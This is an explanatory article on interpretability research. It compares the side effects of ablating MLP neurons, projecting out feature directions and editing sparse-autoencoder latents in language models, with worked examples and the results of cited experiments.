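# Side effects of ablating neurons compared with intervening on feature directions and sparse-autoencoder latents

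## Neurons, feature directions and SAE latents

Researchers can change how a language model behaves without retraining it by overwriting some of its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They then look at how the output changes. They might switch off single neurons, remove a direction from the model's activation space, or change a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to break the activations into simpler parts.

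An intervention's target effect is the change in behaviour the researcher wants. Most interventions also have side effects, which are all the other changes they cause. For example, an edit that stops a model from writing French may also make its Italian worse. An intervention is specific if its side effects are small relative to its target effect. Many researchers have expected interventions on feature directions and SAE latents to be more specific than interventions on neurons, based on a theory of how networks store information.

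### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

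A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update of the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

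The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix that produces a longer vector, typically four times the width of the residual stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The classic choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. The numbers after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix are the MLP neurons. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 of them in each of its 26 layers, or about 240,000 in all.

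Another way to write the same computation shows what a neuron contributes:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i n_i(h)\, v_i + b.$$

Here $n_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is that neuron's fixed output vector, and $b$ is a constant. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron in this sum as a memory cell, with the activation as its coefficient. Newer models compute $n_i$ as a product of two terms (the SwiGLU design), but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum keeps its form. Switching off a neuron therefore deletes one vector from the sum, regardless of why the neuron was active.

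### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Few features in language models seem to have a dedicated neuron, which makes it harder to choose an intervention. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives like "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

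Such neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues' definition requires both that the neuron is active on unrelated inputs and that changing it affects behaviour connected with both concepts. The second condition is the important one for side effects, because a neuron could be active on Korean text without any later layer using that activity.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature that does not line up with any neuron can still correspond to a vector in activation space. Adding this vector to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the feature, and the dot product of the vector with the current activation (the feature's readout) measures how strongly the feature is present. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. The hypothesis works well for some concepts and fails for others, and Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation.

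Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, but when they were usually inactive, it stored more of them in directions that were not all perpendicular.

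The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readouts of all features with overlapping directions shift slightly. A network can tolerate this if features are rarely active together and a threshold like ReLU's removes the small errors before they reach later layers.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but there are other possible explanations. The simplest, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out, is that feature directions may be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another. Suppose a network has one on-or-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires on two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without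 superposition. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. The case against ablating neurons hardly depends on it, since ablating a shared neuron affects several features whatever the cause of the sharing, but the case for intervening on directions does depend on it.

### The prediction

An example with two neurons and two features shows why ablating a neuron can affect more than one feature. Feature F has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature G has the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is at right angles to F. Switching off the first neuron halves the readout of both features. Removing F completely requires switching off the second neuron too, which also removes G. Removing F's direction instead eliminates F and leaves G at full strength.

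Adding a feature H along the first axis, (1, 0), puts three features in two dimensions, so they are in superposition. Removing F's direction now removes half of H's readout. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions, so a cosine of 0.1 means a loss of one per cent. The theory therefore predicts small but nonzero side effects from removing a direction. Elhage and colleagues warned in their work on toy models that under superposition "one can't simply remove a direction", even a known feature direction. They were discussing a procedure that removes features one at a time to find the next, but the geometry is the same.

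The neuron half of the prediction is the older one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that disabling a node in a distributed system affects more than the functions associated with that node. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply this to facts in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They argue that a model stores more facts than it has neurons, so each fact is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps store several facts.

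Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) stated the other half outright in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. They wrote that methods that translate neurons into single-concept features "should have a significant advantage" over methods that pick sets of neurons, but that nobody had benchmarked this.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested for collateral damage using words with two senses. It set groups of neurons to their average activation and measured the harm to each sense. Ablating neurons that did not distinguish the two senses of "match" damaged both equally, as predicted. But ablating neurons chosen for their preference for one sense was 5.5 times as targeted for "match" and 12 times as targeted for "light". Some sets of neurons are therefore fairly selective, and the collateral damage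 depends a good deal on which ones an experimenter picks.

### How researchers find directions

The method of finding a feature direction that takes the least computation is to average the activations on inputs with the feature, average those on inputs without it, and take the difference. An older version uses one example on each side, taking the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman" as a gender direction. A direction that works may capture only part of how the model represents a feature. For example, a single residual-stream direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues note that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

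Researchers can also train a direction, or a subspace of several directions, for a particular purpose. The methods that Huang and colleagues compare include adversarial probing and Distributed Alignment Search. Adversarial probing is trained to find a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from recovering an attribute. Distributed Alignment Search copies the content of a subspace from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and adjusts the subspace until the model's answer about the attribute changes accordingly. Huang and colleagues also introduce a multi-task version, which trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged as well. Because this version is trained for specificity, it is a demanding standard for anything found without labels.

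An SAE needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one SAE latent, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* were trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the paper studies one with 4,096 most closely. Other groups train SAEs on the MLP's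 output or on the residual stream.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose thinking of a latent as two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the latent is active, and the decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Ablating the latent removes that contribution, so it changes nothing at positions where the latent was inactive.

SAEs fall short of the ideal of one latent per feature in two ways. The first is the reconstruction error, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which no latent gives access to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1 to 15 per cent of the variance for SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The error was much larger in the middle-layer SAEs that Ye and colleagues tested, at about 30 per cent of the variance for Gemma-2 2B and about 40 per cent for Llama-3.1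 8B.

Latents also differ from features, although many papers call them "SAE features". They have no labels after training, so researchers must work out which ones are relevant to the behaviour they are studying. One feature may be split across several latents. A general latent may also fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent represents instead, a problem known as absorption. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list both problems among the reasons why latents can be polysemantic too, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

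Researchers disagree about how much purer latents are than neurons. Chen and colleagues had a language model predict when a unit would be active, and latents trained on the residual stream scored about four times as high as neurons. Ye and colleagues found that MLP neurons and SAE latents scored in a similar range on a standard set of eight metrics. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chen's group scored units tied to particular facts, while Ye's scored the units of a layer more generally. Both results are mainly about how well people or models can describe a unit, and removing a unit with a clear description can still do damage.

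### Two meanings of "neuron"

The neuron baseline also varies because papers define "neuron" differently. Chen and colleagues mean an MLP neuron, as above. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word for a single dimension of any component's output, so a layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64. Marks and colleagues say in a footnote that their neurons need not follow a nonlinearity. The neurons in *RAVEL* are the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state in Llama2-7B. "Hidden dimension" is a clearer name for such a coordinate, whether in the residual stream or any other activation vector.

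An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with individual neurons. Researchers call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so one could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's outputs. In practice the coordinates are less arbitrary than this would imply, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Still, a single dimension of the residual stream is a weak candidate for a meaningful unit.

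Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer MLP neurons than MLP output coordinates to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier work had used the output coordinates as the neuron baseline. The experiment did not measure side effects, but it means that showing a direction outperforms a set of hidden dimensions, such as these coordinates, does not establish that it outperforms a set of MLP neurons.

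To test whether directions and latents have the predicted advantage, both kinds of intervention must therefore target the same behaviour, with the neurons clearly identified.

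## What each intervention changes in the activations

Neuron ablations, direction removals and latent edits all replace an activation vector $h$ at some point in the network with an edited vector $h'$, and the remaining layers then run on $h'$. Each edit adds or subtracts a multiple of a fixed vector. Its side effects depend on which vector that is and on what determines the multiple.

### Editing neurons and directions

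Write $e_k$ for the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h_k$ for the activation of neuron $k$. Zero ablation and mean ablation are

$$h' = h - h_k\, e_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (h_k - \bar h_k)\, e_k,$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the neuron's average over some dataset. The choice matters for a neuron whose usual value is far from zero. If it averages 3 and rarely falls below 2, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they almost never received in training, and some of the resulting damage has nothing to do with the information the neuron carried. Mean ablation removes only the variation from one input to the next. The average can also depend on position: Marks and colleagues computed a separate one for each token position when their prompts followed a template. The choice does not always change the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*,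 zeroed sets of MLP neurons to see which tasks suffered, repeated the experiments with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions.

Removing a unit direction $d$ means subtracting the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (d\cdot h)\, d.$$

The readout of $d$ is then zero, because $d\cdot h' = d\cdot h - d\cdot h$. Zeroing a neuron is the special case $d = e_k$. Removing a subspace means subtracting the components along perpendicular unit directions that span it.

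Later layers can write a removed component back, so researchers often repeat the projection throughout the network. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent true and false statements, applies it at every layer and token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests a direction from layer 40 that was associated with derailed answers. Removing it at all 80 layers cut the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Repeating the projection also affects more features, because any feature that overlaps with the direction loses part of its readout, even at layers that play no role in the target behaviour.

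### Editing latents

For an SAE latent with activation $f_i(h)$ and decoder vector $d_i$, ablating it and clamping it to $-c$ are

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\, d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - \big(f_i(h) + c\big)\, d_i.$$

Unlike ablation, clamping a latent also changes tokens where the latent is inactive, unless the experimenter clamps it only where it is active. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) applied this restriction in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They clamped latents to negative values because setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect on an answer about hazardous biology.

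Clamping a latent to a positive value can raise it in some contexts and lower it in others, as Duan (2026) points out in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. For example, clamping to 2 lowers a latent that was at 5 and raises one that was at 0.5. Duan instead adds a fixed multiple of the decoder vector, $h' = h + \alpha d_i$, which is the same edit in every context and does not use the encoder.

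Mean-ablating a latent adds $(r - f_i(h))\, d_i$ to the activation for a reference value $r$, in the notation of Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Where the latent is inactive, this adds $r\, d_i$ to an activation that ordinary ablation would leave unchanged. Mean ablation is often gentler for a neuron, but for a rarely active latent it is somewhat less selective than ordinary ablation. The same issue arises with resampling. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced a latent's activation with random draws from that latent's own distribution, in one version at every token and in another only where the latent was active.

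### Copying values from another input

Instead of choosing a number, an experimenter can copy one from a run on a different input. If $h^*$ is the activation at the matching position in that run, the versions for a neuron, a direction and a group $G$ of latents are

$$h' = h + (h^*_k - h_k)\, e_k, \qquad h' = h + \big(d\cdot h^* - d\cdot h\big)\, d, \qquad h' = h + \sum_{i\in G}\big(f_i(h^*) - f_i(h)\big)\, d_i.$$

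Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, copied the values of groups of 6 or 12 latents from one input to another, for example to make a model prefer "are" to "is" after a singular subject. This changes nothing where the two inputs have the same values, so a well-matched pair limits the edit to the property that differs. The model produces each copied value naturally, but the combination with the rest of the activation may be unusual.

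### How overlap becomes a side effect

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, $h = \sum_j x_j d_j$, where the $d_j$ are unit vectors and the $x_j$ are the strengths of the features. To see what an intervention does to a bystander, let feature $j$ be the only active one, with strength 1. Then $h = d_j$, and the readout of feature $j$ is 1. Zeroing neuron $k$ changes the readout to

$$d_j\cdot\big(d_j - d_{jk}\, e_k\big) = 1 - d_{jk}^2,$$

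where $d_{jk}$ is the feature's weight on that neuron. Projecting out a direction $d$ changes it to

$$d_j\cdot\big(d_j - (d\cdot d_j)\, d\big) = 1 - (d\cdot d_j)^2.$$

The loss is the square of the overlap because the overlap determines both how much the intervention subtracts and how much of the subtracted vector appears in the readout. For a latent $i$, the readout becomes $1 - f_i(d_j)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$, which is still 1 if feature $j$ does not activate the latent.

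On average, zeroing one neuron harms unrelated features no more than projecting out one direction does. The squared weights of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a space of $n$ dimensions they average $1/n$ per neuron, and a random direction has an expected squared cosine of $1/n$ with the vector. The two operations differ in how much of the target feature they remove. If the target has equal weights on 100 of 1,000 neurons, projecting out its direction removes it entirely and reduces a typical unrelated feature's readout by 0.1 per cent. Zeroing one of the 100 neurons causes the same 0.1 per cent reduction but removes only 1 per cent of the target. Removing the whole target this way requires zeroing all 100 neurons, which reduces a typical unrelated feature's readout by 10 per cent. The two operations are identical for a feature that lies on a single neuron.

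Real features are not random vectors, and related ones may overlap much more than this average.

### A worked example

Let two neurons carry three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

Each intervention aims to remove feature 2. For the neuron ablation, we zero neuron 2 because it accounts for three quarters of that feature's squared length ($0.866^2 = 0.75$). For the latent intervention, we assume an ideal SAE whose decoder vectors are the feature directions and whose encoder is $f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i\cdot h)$. The table shows each feature's readout when only that feature is active.

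| Intervention | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (target) | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero neuron 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Project out $d_2$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ablate latent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing the neuron leaves a quarter of the target and also a quarter of feature 3, which has an equally large weight on that neuron. The projection removes the target completely, along with a quarter of feature 1 and a quarter of feature 3. Ablating the latent has no side effects here, because features 1 and 3 each have a dot product of −0.5 with $d_2$, which the ReLU turns into zero, so there is nothing to subtract.

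The latent does better in this example because all the overlaps are negative. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps as the harmful ones because they are likely to cause spurious activations. If features 1 and 2 had a dot product of 0.3, feature 1 alone would activate latent 2 at 0.3. Ablating the latent would then reduce feature 1's readout by 9 per cent, as much as the projection would. An encoder bias of −0.3 would prevent this, but the latent would then activate at only 0.7 when feature 2 was present at full strength, and ablating it would leave 30 per cent of the feature behind. Some newer SAEs avoid this trade-off by using the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it.

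The example is also a poor model of MLP neurons, because its two neurons can take negative values and respond to every feature that has any weight on them, as hidden dimensions do. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, and zeroing it removes its term $n_k(h)\, v_k$ from the layer's output, which is the same form of edit as ablating a latent. Zeroing a ReLU neuron has no effect on text where it is inactive. Whether a latent is more specific than an MLP neuron therefore depends largely on which is active on fewer unrelated inputs and on how much each one's output vector disturbs other features when it is active.

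### When two features are active together

The cases so far have had only one feature active at a time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this alternating interference and distinguishes it from simultaneous interference, in which both features are active. If two features are independent and each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, both are active on only 0.01 per cent. Ablating a latent that responds only to the first feature would then affect the second in 1 per cent of its occurrences, while projecting out the first feature's direction would affect the second in all of them. Related features coincide more often, and these are the features involved when a researcher wants to remove one topic but keep related topics.

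When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5,\ 0.866)$. The readouts are 0.5 for features 1 and 2 and −1 for feature 3, which is absent. Latent 2 has an activation of 0.5, half the true strength of its feature, because feature 1 reduces feature 2's readout by 0.5.

| Intervention on latent 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (target) | Feature 3 (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
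| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Ablate | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Clamp to −5 | 3.25 | −5 | 1.75 |

Ablating the latent now gives the same result as projecting out $d_2$. The latent's advantage came entirely from inputs where it was inactive. The rise in feature 1's readout from 0.5 to 0.75 partly corrects it, since feature 1's true strength is 1 and feature 2 had been lowering the readout. The ablated activation equals $d_1 + 0.5\, d_2$, so half of feature 2's contribution remains even though its readout is zero.

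Clamping is much more disruptive. It changes the readout of feature $j$ by

$$-\big(f_2(h) + c\big)\,(d_2\cdot d_j),$$

which with $c = 5$ is $-5.5 \times -0.5 = 2.75$ for both bystanders. Feature 1 ends up at more than three times its true strength. Feature 3, which is absent from the input, goes from −1, a value that a later ReLU would turn into zero, to 1.75, which the ReLU would pass on. Any clamp below −1.5 is enough to make its readout positive. Nor does this require two active features. If feature 2 alone is active, the same clamp raises the readouts of features 1 and 3 from −0.5 to 2.5 each.

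The overlap appears only once in this formula, and the size of the edit no longer depends on how strongly the features are present. At a cosine of 0.1, a projection removes only 1 per cent of the other feature, but moving a latent from 5 to −20 shifts that feature's readout by 2.5, whether or not the feature is present. An encoder that is active only on the right tokens confines the damage to those tokens but does not reduce it there. Some later unlearning methods set stricter conditions for applying a clamp.

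Overlap between features that often occur together may be useful, although the discussion so far has treated all overlap as noise. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), networks can arrange correlated features so that each one adds to the readout of the others when they are likely to be present. Removing one such feature also removes its support for the rest. This side effect would occur even if the intervention removed exactly the target feature's contribution, so it does not come from a badly chosen direction.

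### The encoder's part in the edit

The example shows that a latent's encoder matters as much for specificity as its decoder vector. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, checked this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by shuffling the encoders of trained SAEs among the latents while leaving every decoder vector in place. Li then compared the effect of ablating each original latent with the effect of ablating the shuffled latent that had the same decoder vector. Every pair failed the check, because the two changes in the model's output differed by more than half the size of the change from ablating the original latent.

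Li also gives a formula for how far two ablations differ at the layer where they take place, as a fraction of the first edit's squared size:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder vectors (not the clamp value above), $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. If two latents have identical decoder vectors and equally large activations but $\rho = 0.5$, the difference between the two edits is as large as the first edit. This is a problem for anyone who reuses a latent from another SAE. Li trained SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds and matched their latents by decoder vector. Between 12 and 70 per cent of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

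Even with a fixed dictionary, there is more than one way to assign activations to its latents. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the activations by least squares, using only latents that the original encoder had made active and requiring a reconstruction at least as good as the encoder's. The resulting edits could differ from the original edits in both direction and size. On 24 inputs about gender agreement, the directions were nearly the same, but the sizes varied differently across tokens.

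### From readouts to behaviour

A shift in a readout changes behaviour only if later layers respond to it. For small edits, calculus gives an approximation. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the activation of some later feature, then adding $\alpha d_i$ to $h$ changes it by about

$$\alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_i,$$

which Duan uses to explain why some latents disturb many later features. What matters is the overlap between the decoder vector and the directions to which later layers are sensitive. These need not be the directions in which the current layer represents its features.

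Guo and colleagues give an example in which the smaller of two edits had the larger effect. They had Gemma-2 9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated two latents separately. Ablating the first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the second changed the activations by only a quarter as much but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results well, and across four pairs of models and SAEs it gave the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of single-latent ablations that had any effect.

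In the two-neuron example, doubling the edit doubles the shift in every readout, but in language models larger edits can do disproportionate harm. *ScopeSAE* (2026) measures side effects partly by the ratio of the edited model's perplexity to the original's, where higher perplexity means worse predictions of text. When the intervention strength doubled from 10 to 20, this ratio grew by a factor of 4.34 for TopK, a standard type of SAE, and by a factor of 1.60 for the SAE design that the paper proposes. The harm from a stronger edit therefore also depends on the SAE design.

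### Reconstruction error

The latent formulas above all start from the original activation $h$. A common alternative is to encode $h$, change one latent, decode the result and write that in place of $h$. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ is its error, ablating latent $i$ in this way gives

$$h' = \hat h - f_i(h)\, d_i = h - \varepsilon - f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Replacing the activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error. This happens at every token, including those where the latent is inactive, so the edit changes activations even on unrelated text, where it should have no effect.

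The reconstruction error can easily be larger than the intended edit. Suppose that an SAE misses 30 per cent of the variance, as the middle-layer SAEs for Gemma-2 2B did, and that 60 active latents make equal, perpendicular contributions to the other 70 per cent. Each latent then accounts for a little over 1 per cent of the variance, and the error vector is about five times as long as the contribution the experimenter meant to remove.

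Marks and colleagues severely disrupted Pythia-70M when they left out the errors of their residual-stream SAEs, even though those errors made up at most 15 per cent of the variance. The model could no longer reach its usual performance on verb agreement. Leaving out the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs did less damage. One reason may be that the residual stream carries everything that later layers receive, while an MLP or attention SAE covers only what one component adds.

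Adding the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ back fixes this. The result, $h' = \hat h - f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon$, is the same as subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) recommends this for image models, because decoding the edited code would mix the intended change with errors in every dimension. Guo and colleagues keep the error in all their interventions. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding decoder vectors directly to the activation. Liu and Deng describe ablation both as setting a latent to zero and decoding again, and as subtracting its contribution once, but the two are equivalent only if the error is kept.

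When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, running the SAE without an edit leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the intervention. Without the error term, a fair baseline is the model run on the unedited reconstruction. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original model would count the SAE's general inaccuracy as a side effect of removing one latent. Neuron ablation does not introduce this error.

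Part of the target feature may be in the SAE error, and if the error is kept, editing the latents can't change that part. Editing latents can still have a strong effect on the target. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects by ablating only a few latents, with all the SAE errors still in place.

When an experimenter replaces activations with SAE reconstructions at several layers, every SAE after the first receives an input that earlier replacements have already altered. *ReSAE* (2026) notes that these inputs can drift away from the activations on which the later SAEs were trained. It therefore subtracts from each later activation the part that is predictable from the previous reconstruction, and gives the SAE only the remainder. Adding the reconstruction errors back removes the drift that comes from reconstruction, but a deliberate edit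 at an early layer still changes the inputs to later encoders and can change which of their latents are active.

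## Choosing units, matching strengths and measuring side effects

Suppose a researcher ablates 200 neurons in one run and a single SAE latent in another, and finds that ablating the latent did less harm to unrelated behaviour. Latents may be more specific, or the researcher may have chosen the latent more carefully, edited it more weakly, or ablated neurons in more layers. To rule out these differences in method, a fair comparison selects neurons and latents by the same criterion and tests both at the same layers over a range of strengths. It then compares their side effects when the target effects are equal, and again when the sizes of the edits are equal. Controls show how much damage any intervention of the same kind would do.

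### Choosing neurons and latents

Researchers usually find latents by ranking them by how strongly their activations correlate with the behaviour, or by their coefficients in a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the output from the activations. Guo and colleagues proved that these scores do not in general determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect.

Write $F(h)$ for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. A set of prompts reveals $F$ only at the activations those prompts produce. Take a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between these activations, pick one of them, $h_1$, and define

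$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta\cdot(h - h_1).$$

The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ give the same outputs and the same discovery scores. But adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes $F_\zeta$ by $\zeta\cdot u$ more than it changes $F$. Since $\zeta$ can have any length and either sign, the scores are compatible with any effect unless $u$ lies within the span of the observed differences. In Guo's evaluation data, $u$ rarely lay within that span. Each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those dimensions.

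Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the output.

Across the four pairs of models and SAEs, a small push along a latent's decoder vector typically had only 3 to 5 per cent of the effect that the probe coefficient implied. In the single-latent ablations described earlier, the gradient nearly always gave the right sign, but the probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Some of the probe's errors were predictions of no change, because its input came only from the last token and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones.

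The gradient offers a criterion that works for both kinds of unit. To first order, ablating latent $i$ or neuron $k$ changes the output by

$$-\sum_t f_i(h_t)\; d_i\cdot\nabla_{h_t}F \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\sum_t n_{k,t}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n_{k,t}},$$

where $t$ runs over token positions. One backward pass per prompt gives the estimate for every unit at once. Guo's group used it to select up to ten latents per task. On new prompts, ablating these sets had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. The estimate is only reliable for moderate edits. When they pushed latents to five times their maximum activation, most of the real effects differed from the estimate by more than half its size, so a strong clamp has to be run to know what it does.

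These experiments measured effects only on the target output, so they do not show that latents chosen by gradient have smaller side effects. A researcher could, however, compute the same estimate for other behaviours and avoid units that score highly there. The experiments do show that it is unfair to compare latents picked by their effect with neurons picked by their activity, because the selection rule gives the latents an advantage.

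### Latents from another training run

MLP neurons are part of the model, but SAE latents depend on which SAE is used, and even on its random seed. To test whether an ablation carries over from one seed to another, Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each one with its match in each of the other four, using a one-to-one matching that maximized the overall similarity between paired decoder vectors.

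Let $\delta$ be the change in the model's output from ablating a latent, and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match. The pair passes if

$$\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert \le \tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

with both lengths taken over all image patches and all test images. A match whose ablation has exactly half the effect, in the same direction, just passes.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
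|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

Chance does not explain the passes, because no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents or gave the second SAE random decoder vectors. Dictionary size seems to matter a good deal, since the pass rate was 41 per cent instead of 70 for layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, the setting Li used to develop the test.

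A low side effect measured on one latent may therefore be specific to the SAE it came from. Repeating the selection and the ablation on SAEs from several seeds would show how much the result varies, but few comparisons with neurons do this. Li did not measure side effects or test language models, so the size of the problem for side effects in language models is unknown. Checking it need not take much compute, because Li's formula for the difference between two ablations at the edited layer does not require running the rest of the model. The formula predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

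### Sweeping the strength

A researcher can strengthen an intervention by ablating more neurons, clamping a latent to a more negative value, or subtracting a larger multiple of a direction. Comparing interventions at only one setting each can give the wrong answer, as in the example below, which uses invented numbers. The target effect is the drop in accuracy on questions in French, and the side effect is the drop on questions in Italian.

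| Intervention (invented data) | Target effect (points) | Side effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate 10 neurons | 10 | 1 |
| Ablate 50 neurons | 30 | 4 |
| Ablate 200 neurons | 60 | 12 |
| Clamp latent to −1 | 10 | 1 |
| Clamp latent to −5 | 30 | 6 |
| Clamp latent to −20 | 60 | 20 |

Someone who compared ablating 200 neurons with clamping the latent to −1 would report that the latent did a twelfth of the damage. Dividing each side effect by its target effect would still make the latent look twice as specific, with a ratio of 0.1 against 0.2, because side effects here grow faster than target effects. The two interventions do equal damage when both have a target effect of 10 points, and ablating neurons does less damage when both have a target effect of 30 or 60 points.

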